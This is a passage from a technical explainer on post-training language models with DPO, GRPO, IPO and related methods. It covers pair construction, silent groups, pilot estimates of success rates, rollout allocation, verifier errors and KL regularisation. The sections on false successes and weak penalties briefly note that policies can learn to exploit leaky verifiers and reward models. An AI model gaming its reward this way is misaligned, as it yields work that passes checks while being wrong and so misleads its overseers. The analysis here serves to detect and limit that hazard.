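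Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for labels that are binary and unbalanced, and expect DPO to do better on preference pairs with little noise. A verifier's labels on a hard task are binary, very unbalanced and, if the tests are good, nearly free of noise, so this advice does not settle which method to use.

### Online and iterative DPO

The stored pairs of offline DPO soon cease to resemble what the policy writes. Online DPO keeps the loss and replaces the pairs, in a cycle:

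1. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Compare or score them with a judge, which may be a person, a reward model, another language model or a verifier.
3. Form pairs, and skip any prompt whose responses show no difference.
4. Take a DPO step on the pairs, and go back to the first step with the updated policy.

*SAIL* (2026), a paper on training image generators, describes a version by Guo and colleagues in which a language model picks the better of two fresh responses. Other versions use the policy's own implicit reward as the judge, which requires fewer labels but adds the policy's existing errors to its training data. In the programmer's case, the test suite acts as the judge.

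Iterative DPO repeats the same cycle in large rounds. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), the current model generates reasoning and answers for the training problems, and the trainer builds a dataset of pairs from them. The next model starts from the current model's weights, trains on that dataset, and then generates the responses for the following round. The loss also includes the negative log-likelihood of the winning response, which raises the winner's probability directly instead of only relative to the loser's.

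The pairs go out of date as the model trains within a round, then are replaced with fresh ones for the next. Lanchantin and colleagues explored this middle ground between offline and online training by updating the generating model at intervals. Some developers use the approach in production. According to Lambert, Liquid AI trained its LFM2 models of November 2025 with a form of DPO on "semi-online" data, followed by a final stage of reinforcement learning with a verifier.

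### Building pairs from a verifier's marks

A verifier scores individual responses, so the trainer needs a rule for turning those scores into pairs. The simplest rule picks one correct response and one incorrect response at random from the group. A second rule pairs the best response with the worst, which suits graded scores. With 0/1 scores, responses tie for best and for worst, and breaking those ties at random gives the first rule again. A third rule uses every pair with unequal scores. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes RRHF, which applies a ranking loss to all such pairs in a list of responses.

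If k of G responses pass, there are k(G − k) pairs of one passing and one failing response. One success among eight therefore gives seven pairs, but they are not independent evidence because they all share the same winner. If that program passed only because the tests missed a bug, all seven pairs treat an incorrect program as correct. Together, the pairs show that one program passed and seven failed, which is the same information GRPO would get from the group.

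On the first step every pair has the same DPO weight, β/2, so averaging over the seven pairs gives

(β/2) · (ḡ₊ − ḡ₋)

where ḡ₊ and ḡ₋ are again the average gradients of the successes and the failures. This is GRPO's contrast with a different factor in front. A single random pair gives the same contrast on average, but with more noise, because it uses only one of the seven failures.

The choice of rule also determines how much weight each prompt gets. In a sum over all pairs, a group with four successes contributes sixteen pairs, while a group with one success contributes seven.

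| Rule | Weight, one success in eight | Weight, four successes in eight | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one random pair per prompt | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| DPO, sum over all pairs | 7 | 16 | 44% |
| GRPO | 0.331 | 0.500 | 66% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.109 | 0.250 | 44% |

The weights in the DPO rows are pair counts in units of β/2, and they hold only for the first step. When all pairs are used, DPO initially weights prompts as Dr. GRPO does. When one pair is used per prompt, DPO gives a rarely solved task as much weight as one solved half the time, as long as the group contains at least one success.

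If a verifier gives every program in a group the same mark, the group yields no preference pair. Pairs built from a verifier's marks cannot contain information that the marks lack, and they may contain less. For example, a single pair of one passing and one failing program does not show whether one or seven of the eight programs in a group passed.

Some rules do produce a pair from such a group, by bringing in something besides the verdict. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, train agents that search the web and run code. They sample four attempts at each task and give each attempt the score

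S = R − 0.05 · (tool calls / most tool calls in the group) − 0.05 · (steps / most steps in the group)

where R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The highest-scoring attempt becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring attempt the rejected one. The two deductions add up to at most 0.1, so a correct attempt always outranks an incorrect one. But applied to four failures, the rule would prefer the one with fewer tool calls and steps. That comparison contains new information, about economy, and on a hard task giving up early is economical.

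### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

Because GRPO and DPO both contrast right and wrong responses, researchers dispute whether they are really the same method. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that GRPO "is secretly DPO". It says the group's real use is to supply right and wrong responses to contrast, and that a larger group only averages over more of them. The usual account is that GRPO needs a large group to estimate the average reward accurately. Two responses to the same prompt from the same model have much in common, so subtracting one gradient from the other removes shared noise. If the two gradients have a correlation of 0.8, the best such subtraction removes 64% of the variance.

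A group needs at least two responses to contain a contrast. In a group of two, if one response passes and the other fails, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If both pass or both fail, both advantages are zero. Averaged over many groups, these advantages still reflect how hard the task is. If each response passes with probability p, a passing response has a failing partner with probability 1 − p, so its average advantage is 1 − p. A failing response's average advantage is −p. With a reward R of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, both averages equal R − p, the same advantage that Dr. GRPO gives with a very large group.

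Wu and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using groups of two responses and groups of sixteen. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the average performance of groups of sixteen, with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH averaged 75.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark with groups of two and 75.9% with groups of sixteen. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a second dataset lost more than four points on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, when the groups were smaller.

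This is good evidence that GRPO can work with very small groups, but the experiment only compares GRPO runs with each other, so it does not show whether DPO would have done as well.

It also provides little evidence about rare successes, because the starting models already solved 32% to 65% of MATH-500. For hard questions, Wu and colleagues instead prove that eight rounds of two attempts are at least as likely to include a success as one round of sixteen, provided the success rate never falls below its starting value between rounds. If the success rate stays at p = 0.001, the chance is about 1.6% either way. But the proof assumes an equal total number of attempts, and in the main experiments the small groups had an eighth as many. At the same rate, two attempts have a 0.2% chance of including a success.

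Truong and colleagues state a theorem relating GRPO to DPO when rewards are 0 or 1, there is no clipping, and each group contains both right and wrong answers. GRPO's update is the average of g(y₊) − g(y₋) over all right-wrong pairs, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DPO's update averages the same differences, but weights each one by β · σ(−m), which is always positive.

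Truong and colleagues conclude that DPO "preserves the same optimization direction as GRPO". That holds for each pair, but not necessarily for the sum. Suppose the pair from task A pulls one model parameter by +1 and the pair from task B pulls it by −1. Task A's group is evenly split between successes and failures, and task B's has one success in eight. GRPO's update is 0.500 − 0.331 = +0.169. If the policy already ranks A's pair correctly and B's wrongly, with the margins of 2 and −2 used earlier, DPO's update is 0.012 − 0.088 = −0.076. The two methods move the parameter in opposite directions even though they use the same pairs and give each pair a positive weight.

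Their own results show that the shared differences do not make the methods interchangeable. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, DPO on whole attempts scored 21.3%, against 33.1% for Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for agents. It also scored lower on the other three benchmarks. Their full method reached 41.7% on GAIA, but it also compares matching steps within the two attempts and gives hard pairs extra weight.

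Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, takes the opposite side. Gaikwad's algorithm, Opal, reduces preference objectives to a standard form or produces a counterexample that rules this out. Of 33 methods, ten share one form, including DPO itself, and GRPO and KTO do not reduce to any. The counterexample for GRPO uses four responses, a to d, with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2:

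- In a group of only a and b, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2. The advantages are +1 and −1, a difference of 2.0.
- In a group of all four, the mean is 0.425 and the standard deviation is 0.438. The advantages of a and b are +1.31 and +0.40, a difference of 0.91 (0.89 with Gaikwad's rounding).

In the larger group, GRPO separates a and b less than half as strongly and now raises the probability of both, even though nothing about either response has changed. No fixed way of scoring responses one by one can reproduce this behaviour. In DPO, by contrast, the margin between two responses depends only on those responses, the prompt and the two policies.

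The counterexample depends on dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, the advantages of a and b differ by 0.4 in both groups. The counterexample also works with 0/1 rewards instead of graded ones, where the advantages of a right and a wrong response differ by 2.0 in a group of two and by 3.0 in a group of eight with one success.

Gaikwad's result is compatible with the theorem. GRPO and DPO can use the same pairwise differences and still be different objectives, because the theorem doesn't specify the weights, and the counterexample concerns those weights. Gaikwad also warns that equivalence in Opal's sense is about which responses an objective favours, and that equivalent objectives can still train differently. So neither result shows which method will score higher on a given task.

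## Estimating how often training will give a signal

When every response in a group gets the same reward, GRPO's advantages for that group are zero, so a trainer should estimate before training how often this will happen. The trainer can do this in a pilot run by sampling several responses to each prompt from the starting policy and counting how many pass.

### Running the pilot

1. Set the prompt template, temperature and length limit to the values that training will use.
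2. Run a known correct answer to each task through the verifier and make sure that it passes.
3. Sample n responses to each prompt and count the number k that pass.
4. Estimate p for each prompt as k/n. The standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/n), so 8 passes in 64 attempts give 0.125, plus or minus 0.041.

The template alone can change p by a factor of 200. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on GSM8K. With a template that only described the required format, 0.08% of responses were correct. Adding three worked examples raised this to 18.3%. Under the first template, 62.6% of responses had the right format, but many of them contained no real attempt at the problem, and one repeated the question. The low success rate was therefore due more to the template than to the model's arithmetic.

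Step 2 is included because a broken verifier and an impossible task produce the same pilot result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, language models wrote replacement tests for programming tasks, and 61.9% of those tests wrongly rejected the reference solution. Another verifier, which worked without a reference answer, rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter.

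Often no response passes. A prompt with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 tries all fail, p is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Eight failures only show that p is below 31%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Pooling prompts tightens the bound on their average p, but not on the p of any single prompt. If 100 prompts fail eight times each, their average p is below 0.37%, but one of them could still have a p of 20%.

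For planning, a trainer may want a single estimate that is not zero. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jeffreys estimate, (k + ½)/(n + 1), which gives 0.1 after four attempts with no successes. With so few attempts, the estimate depends mostly on the added half. A programmer with a true p of 0.001 would almost always fail all four attempts and get an estimate a hundred times too high. After 300 attempts with no successes, the formula gives 0.0017.

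### The chance of a silent group

If the G responses in a group are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all pass with probability p^G. The two outcomes exclude each other, so the probability of a silent group is their sum:

s(p) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
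| 5% | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 41.1% | 16.8% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt the model solves 95% of the time has the same values as one it solves 5% of the time. For Hou's first template, with p = 0.08% and G = 8, all eight responses fail in 99.4% of groups. A planned run of 6,400 groups would have contained about 40 with any signal. With the worked examples, the formula predicts a signal in 80% of groups.

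Hou's runs fell short of that prediction. In the first batch of 32 groups, 23 gave a signal in one run and 14 in the other. One likely reason is that the 80% comes from the average success rate, while the formula applies to one prompt at a time. If a model always solves half its prompts and never solves the rest, its average p is 0.5 and the formula predicts 0.8% silent groups, but every group is silent.

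Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how large this error can be on nearly 25,000 groups of eight, sampled from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three mathematics datasets. The average success rate was about 25%, for which the formula predicts 9% to 10% silent groups, but 65% to 67% of the groups were silent. A trainer should therefore calculate s(p) for each prompt and average the results.

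*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) points out that uncertainty about a single prompt has a similar effect. When a prompt has a well-measured p of 0.5, a group of eight is silent 0.8% of the time. If the trainer knows nothing about the prompt and treats every p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the best guess for p is also 0.5, but the average of s(p) is 2/(G + 1), or 22% for a group of eight.

### Larger groups do not make successes cheaper

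Going from 8 to 64 responses lowers the silent share at p = 0.001 from 99.2% to 93.8%, but each group also costs eight times as much. The number of informative groups per response is

(1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G) / G ≈ p, as long as G · p is well below 1

If p = 0.001, splitting 64,000 responses into 8,000 groups of eight gives about 64 groups that contain a success. Splitting them into 1,000 groups of 64 gives about 62. Collecting m informative groups takes about m/p responses, so a thousand would take about a million attempts at the repair task.

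Learning can start from very few successes, though unreliably. Hou also trained with a bare-question template, for which p was 0.23%, so each step's 256 responses contained about 0.6 correct ones on average. After 80 steps, one of the two runs had reached 8.9% accuracy and the other 1.3%.

When a pool mixes easy and hard prompts, the share of silent groups falls slowly as group size increases. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 38,000 competition-style problems. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of the problems and solved all eight on 17.1%. During training, 62%, 48%, 37% and 31% of groups were silent at group sizes of 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each doubling removed only about a fifth of the silent groups, because most came from prompts with a success probability p close to 0 or 1.

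### Where to spend the samples

DAPO discards silent groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full, but the discarded responses still take compute to generate. Koyluoglu found that DAPO dropped half of its groups and generated 137 responses per step to use 64. If every prompt in the pool had a p of 0.001, DAPO would have to generate about 125 groups of eight for each one it kept.

Sampling a few responses to each prompt before committing to a full group takes less compute. Pilot-Commit, the method introduced in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026), does this at every training step. For groups of 64, it takes three times as many prompts as the batch needs and samples 16 responses to each. It keeps prompts with a success rate between 12.5% and 75% in this pilot and samples 48 more responses to each. Kim and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion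 parameters on mathematics. With groups of 64 or 128, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy. DAPO needed 2.3 to 4.0 times as many in three settings and never reached that accuracy in the fourth. With groups of 16, the pilot used up half of each group, so the saving shrank and GRPO needed only 1 to 1.4 times as many responses.

Pilot-Commit saves samples partly by postponing hard prompts. To pass its filter, a prompt needs at least two successes in 16 attempts. A prompt with a success probability of p = 0.001 per attempt passes in about one in 8,000 pilots.

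*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) moves samples in the opposite direction. Its method, AdaRoll-GRPO, keeps the total number of responses fixed but decides which prompt to sample before each response. Prompts that already have both a pass and a failure need few more responses, so the spare ones go to prompts whose responses have so far all passed or all failed. Adding the method to GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO raised final accuracy in all 42 comparisons across four models and four datasets. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 48.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO on MATH, but by only 0.15 points for a small Qwen model on GSM8K.

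The two approaches suit different ranges of p. At p = 0.1, increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 12 raises the chance of at least one success from 57% to 72%. At p = 0.001, the same increase raises that chance from 0.8% to 1.2%, and the four extra attempts would almost certainly be more useful elsewhere.

A trainer can also predict difficulty without sampling the current policy on every candidate prompt. Koyluoglu's method sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. During training it tracks how much the rewards vary in each bin and mostly draws from the bins where they vary most, returning now and then to uncertain ones. With eight prompts and eight responses per step, the four approaches compared as follows:

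| Selection method | Accuracy on unseen problems | Silent groups used in training | Responses per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| Dropping never- and always-solved prompts once | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Koyluoglu's bins | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
| DAPO | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

The table leaves out the 303,760 responses used to sort the pool into bins. That is as many as 19 of these training runs use, so the method is worthwhile only if many runs share the bins. Across ten ways of dividing a step between prompts and responses, the share of silent groups removed had no correlation with the gain in accuracy.

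Other predictors need less compute. Sha and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model answer 250 prompts 16 times each, and used its success rates as initial guesses for a 7-billion-parameter model. In the first ten steps, this cut the number of groups that gave no training signal by 55% compared with the same selector without the guesses, with no clear change in accuracy. Combined with DAPO, it reduced the number of responses from 8,256 to 7,381 at equal accuracy. This saved 875 responses per run, but making the guesses took 4,000 responses from the smaller model, each of which needs less compute. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that a small difficulty predictor matched discard-and-refill sampling with 31% to 34% of its responses.

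These selectors favour prompts that are informative now, so they may almost never select a task that the model rarely solves. Koyluoglu's method drew almost no prompts from the never-solved bin, and it did not increase the share of test problems that the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts. Ellison and colleagues instead try to predict which prompts will become informative. They briefly train a copy of the model on 512 prompts and compare every prompt's success rate before and after. A prompt that rises from 5% to 20% gets a high score, while one that rises from 55% to 92% gets almost none, because soon every attempt in its groups will pass. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of informative groups rose from 45.8% to 60.7% and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. The method required extra responses equal to 14.7% of those in the main run. But with four attempts per measurement,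 it can hardly distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 5%.

### When most recorded successes are false

So far we have assumed a perfect verifier. Suppose instead that it passes every correct program and 1% of the wrong ones. In 100,000 attempts at p = 0.001, it passes all 100 correct programs and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. About nine in ten recorded successes are then false, and the pilot estimate of p is 0.011, eleven times the true value.

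A verifier that works well on ordinary tasks can do this badly on hard ones. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers to mathematics problems that rule-based checkers accept are correct. If half of all answers are correct, a checker can reach that figure while passing 1% of the wrong ones, as the verifier in the example does. Tests for code can be much weaker. The original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a stricter set rejected, although only about half of those programs turned out to be wrong. Even if tests accepted wrong programs at half that rate, nearly 99% of the successes recorded at p = 0.001 would be false.

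Random grading errors do not reverse the direction of learning as long as correct answers pass more often than wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) proves this for a simplified model of GRPO. Let p be the probability that an answer is correct, and let J be the pass rate of correct answers minus the pass rate of wrong ones. For a given p, learning speed is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. If all correct answers and 1% of wrong answers pass, J is 0.99 and learning slows by about 1% at p = 0.5. At p = 0.001, the false passes more than triple the standard deviation, and learning slows by 70%. Wrongly failing 1% of correct answers instead would slow learning by less than 1% at either value of p.

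Most experiments showing that GRPO tolerates noise start from a much higher success rate p. Hou flipped 10% of the verifier's marks at random and still got 91% and 106% of the normal improvement in two runs. With p at 18.3%, about a third of the recorded successes were false. With p at 0.1%, the same flip rate would make 99% of them false.

Noise also creates groups that look informative but are not. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, calculates how often this happens when all G responses are correct and the grader wrongly fails each one with probability q:

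1 − (1 − q)^G − q^G

If a grader independently fails each correct response with probability q, the chance that it fails at least one in a group of eight correct responses is 1 − (1 − q)^8. This is 15% at q = 2%, 34% at q = 5% and 57% at q = 10%. If the grader fails exactly one, that response gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35, though all eight are equally good. The same formula gives the chance of at least one false pass among eight wrong programs when q is the chance of a false pass for each program. At q = 1%, 7.7% of all-wrong groups appear to contain a success, while only 0.8% of groups actually contain one when the true success rate is p = 0.001.

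If the errors are random, each of the eight wrong programs is equally likely to get the false pass, so these updates cancel over many groups and add only noise. Sakib tried to remove that noise by giving every response in a group the same grader error. This cut the gradient's variance by 21% to 30%, but a 2-billion-parameter agent trained this way did not learn measurably faster.

Errors in real test suites often repeat instead of cancelling out. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, notes that a weak suite passes the same wrong program every time. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with about a hundred stricter ones. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on unseen tasks differed by only 0.2 points. This result is reassuring for short exercises but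 is weaker evidence for a task with p = 0.001, where a wrong program that always passes could start out ten times as common as a correct one and would get the same advantage as the correct one.

The average error rate does not reveal this danger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an arithmetic task whose verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. When the verifier accepted only wrong answers on one side of the right one, the range of accepted errors halved, but training went worse because the rewards now pushed the model's answers in one direction.

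A pilot can locate such errors with little compute. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and ran them through both sets of tests. The tasks where the two sets disagreed were largely those that later gave false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. When successes are rare, it is also practical to check every one. In the example above, a second test would have to run on only 1,099 of the 100,000 programs. If it also passed 1% of wrong programs, independently of the first, about 10 false successes would remain alongside the 100 real ones.

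## Setting how strongly the policy is held to its reference

The trainer can use a pilot's estimate of p to set an upper limit on β, the strength of the KL penalty. If β is too high for a rarely solved task, even the best policy under the penalty fails almost every time, however long training runs.

### The best success rate under a penalty

The best policy under a KL penalty, from which DPO starts its derivation, is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled. With a verifier's scores of 1 and 0, the passing programs have a total weight of p · e^(1/β) before rescaling and the failing ones 1 − p, where p is the reference policy's success rate. The best reachable success rate is the passing share:

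p* = p · e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p · e^(1/β))

The 96% worked out earlier for p = 0.001 and β = 0.1 is one case of this formula. Other values of p and β give very different ceilings:

| Reference success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% |
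| one in a million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Under the penalty, training can multiply the odds by at most e^(1/β). Going from a 0.1% chance of success to an even chance means multiplying the odds by 999, which requires a β of at most 1/ln 999, or 0.145. Rare successes therefore require a weak penalty, but starting from one in a million, which is a thousand times rarer, only halves the limit, to 0.072.

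GRPO lowers the effective β because it divides the reward, but not the penalty, by the reward's standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that this changes the exponent from 1/β to about 1/(β · √(p(1 − p))), where p is now the current policy's success rate. The square root is never more than 0.5, so the division at least halves the effective β. At p = 0.001 it would cut the effective β by a factor of 32, but only in very large groups. For a group of eight with one success, the factor is about three. The same β therefore holds the policy more tightly in Dr. GRPO or PPO, so a value that works in GRPO is a poor guide for either.

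p* is a ceiling, and training may never get near it. At β = 0.04, the value in DeepSeekMath, the penalty would allow a one-in-a-million success rate to rise above 99.9%, but a trainer would need about a million attempts to see the first success. If the reference gives every correct response a probability of exactly zero, p* is zero at any positive β, because multiplying zero by e^(1/β) changes nothing. Mroueh's theorem on GRPO's success rate accordingly assumes that p is above zero. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, since their output layer gives every token some probability. In practice, though, a correct program with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ is just as unreachable. A β of 0.014 would permit the policy to write it half the time, but sampling would never find it.

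### What a weak penalty lets through

The factor e^(1/β) applies to every output that scores 1, correct or incorrect. The verifier from the previous section passes all correct programs and 1% of wrong ones. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the best policy passes its tests 99.6% of the time but is correct only 9% of the time. Changing β does not help, because the factor is the same for correct and incorrect programs that pass. A stronger penalty only increases the share of programs that fail the tests.

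The danger grows faster with a reward model because its scores have no natural ceiling. Suppose it mistakenly scores one strange response a point higher than every other response, and the reference produces that response one time in a million. The best policy would produce it 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost always at β = 0.05. Verifiers are less vulnerable, but Mroueh points to earlier experiments in which weakly penalised models learned to exploit even verifiable rewards.

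### Why β does not restrain DPO on certain labels

In DPO, β is meant to control how strongly the policy is held to its reference. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that it stops doing so when one response always beats another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win probability of 1 implies an infinite difference in reward, which no finite β can outweigh.

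Suppose there are only two responses, one passing and one failing, and the reference writes each half the time. With scores of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the best policy passes 73% of the time. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the margin grows, so its minimum lies at a policy that never writes the failing response, whether β is 1, 10 or 100.

A verifier's labels always record a 100% preference for one response. Human labels often do too, even when people disagree. If 80% of annotators would choose response A but the dataset holds only one annotator's choice, the recorded preference is 100% for whichever response that annotator chose. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF works better with such labels than DPO does because its reward model never fits them perfectly, which keeps the reward differences finite.

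β does still affect how far DPO moves in a limited time. To reach a margin of 5, the log-probabilities of the two responses, measured against the reference, have to move apart by 50 at β = 0.1 but only by 5 at β = 1. What finally stops the policy is the learning rate and the number of training steps, so a trainer who uses DPO on a verifier's labels has to treat those as part of the regularisation.

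### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to restore the restraint. They replace the unbounded Bradley-Terry reward with a probability, g(y), the chance that y beats a response drawn at random from the distribution that produced the data. Because g lies between 0 and 1, the KL penalty can always compete with it. The best policy is again the reference reweighted, this time by e^(g/β). Write d for the change in the log-odds between two responses:

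d = log( π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x) ) − log( π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x) )

At the best policy, d equals (g(y₊) − g(y₋))/β. A trainer does not know g, but the paper proves that fitting d to single labels by squared error gives the same answer on average. Each recorded comparison counts twice. Read as "winner against loser" its label is 1 and the target for d is 1/β. Read as "loser against winner" its label is 0 and the target is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant,

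loss = ( d − 1/(2β) )²

DPO's margin m is β · d, so IPO in effect aims for a margin of exactly ½ and pulls the policy back if it overshoots. In a test with three responses, where A had beaten B and C, and B had beaten C, DPO ended up always choosing A at every β tested. IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large. The test trained only three adjustable numbers, not a language model.

IPO's finite target can be too small when successes are rare. At β = 0.1 it is 5, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by e⁵, or 148. If the reference is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain failing program as a certain passing one, a policy that meets the target exactly is still nearly seven times as likely to write the failing one. If ties count as coin flips, a passing program's g exceeds a failing program's by exactly ½, whatever p is, so IPO at a given β has the same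 best success rate as a reward-based method at twice that β. With p = 0.001 and both methods at β = 0.1, the best success rate is 0.13 for IPO and 0.96 for the reward-based method. Lowering β to about 0.07 raises IPO's best rate to one half.

IPO also changes the policy on prompts where the reference needs no change. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO, improving the policy on prompts where the reference is poor must move it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference was already ideal. Suppose 70% of users prefer a short answer and 30% a long one, and the reference already writes them in that proportion. At β = 0.1, IPO's optimum is 95% short answers and DPO's is over 99.9%. RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward model would have the same optimum as DPO, so the problem is not limited to preference-based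 methods. This shift does no harm on a pass/fail task, where it can only make an already correct policy more reliable. It matters when the training set mixes such tasks with questions of taste.

A further drawback is that g depends on the opponents. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed way of sampling pairs guarantees that IPO favours a response that beats all others. For example, suppose A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 99% of the time. If all three are sampled equally, B has a higher g than A (0.63 against 0.57), even though A beats B. A verifier's marks cannot produce this reversal, because every passing program beats every failing one.

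### Responses that appear in no pair

DPO and IPO share a gap that no setting of β closes. Both losses look only at the two responses in each pair, and a policy has to spread its probability over all the others too. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a small example with three possible responses and a dataset of one pair, in which y₁ beats y₂:

| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
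|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A minimiser of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy produces y₁ with probability a and y₂ with probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is 0, however the remaining probability is distributed. The second policy in the table therefore minimises the DPO loss, although it nearly always produces y₃, a response that the reference never produces and nobody has judged. RLHF's optimal policy never produces y₃, because it multiplies the reference's probability for each response, which is zero for y₃. IPO can still put most of the probability on y₃, because it fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂.

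The example proves that such a policy minimises the loss, but not that training will find it. If each response had its own parameter, gradient steps on this pair would never raise the probability of y₃. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so changing the probabilities of two can raise that of a third. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses. For one response missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. Their reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty, which acts on the policy's own samples, kept the probabilities of those responses low.

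The example also assumes that the label is certain, which implies an infinite reward in RLHF. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, avoid this by assuming bounded rewards and an implicit reward that is almost correct on the reference's own responses. Suppose DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.01 for every response that the reference can generate. At β = 0.1, the policy then gives each of them e^(−0.1), or 90%, of its correct probability. The missing 10% can go to responses that the reference never generates, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

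Song and colleagues express the difference between the two families as two conditions on coverage, meaning how well the reference's responses represent those of other policies:

- **Global coverage** requires π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) to stay below some constant C for every response and every policy that training could produce.
- **Local coverage** requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

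DPO and IPO need global coverage for any guarantee. RLHF needs only local coverage, because if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of its best policy from the reference cannot exceed 2R/β. In both cases the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C · √ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference's responses.

When successes are rare, this guarantee is nearly useless for either family. A policy that always repairs the function writes working programs a thousand times as often as the reference does, so C is at least 1,000, and √ε must be well below 0.001 for the bound to be informative. But the theorem concerns learned rewards, so a reward-based method that runs an accurate verifier on fresh programs has no reward-learning error to magnify.

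Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) is a fix for DPO suggested by this analysis. It keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh responses, which need no labels. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for plain DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference was also lower, at 49 rather than 69. HyPO is less convenient than DPO because it has to generate responses during training, but it still needs no reward model or critic.

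### Chi-squared regularisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL divergence is the wrong measure. It penalises the logarithm of the ratio z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), so making a response a thousand times as likely adds only about seven to the penalty each time the policy writes it. The chi-squared divergence penalises z itself. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log z in the loss with z + log z. It also clips the margin, so the loss levels off at a finite value even when a label is certain.

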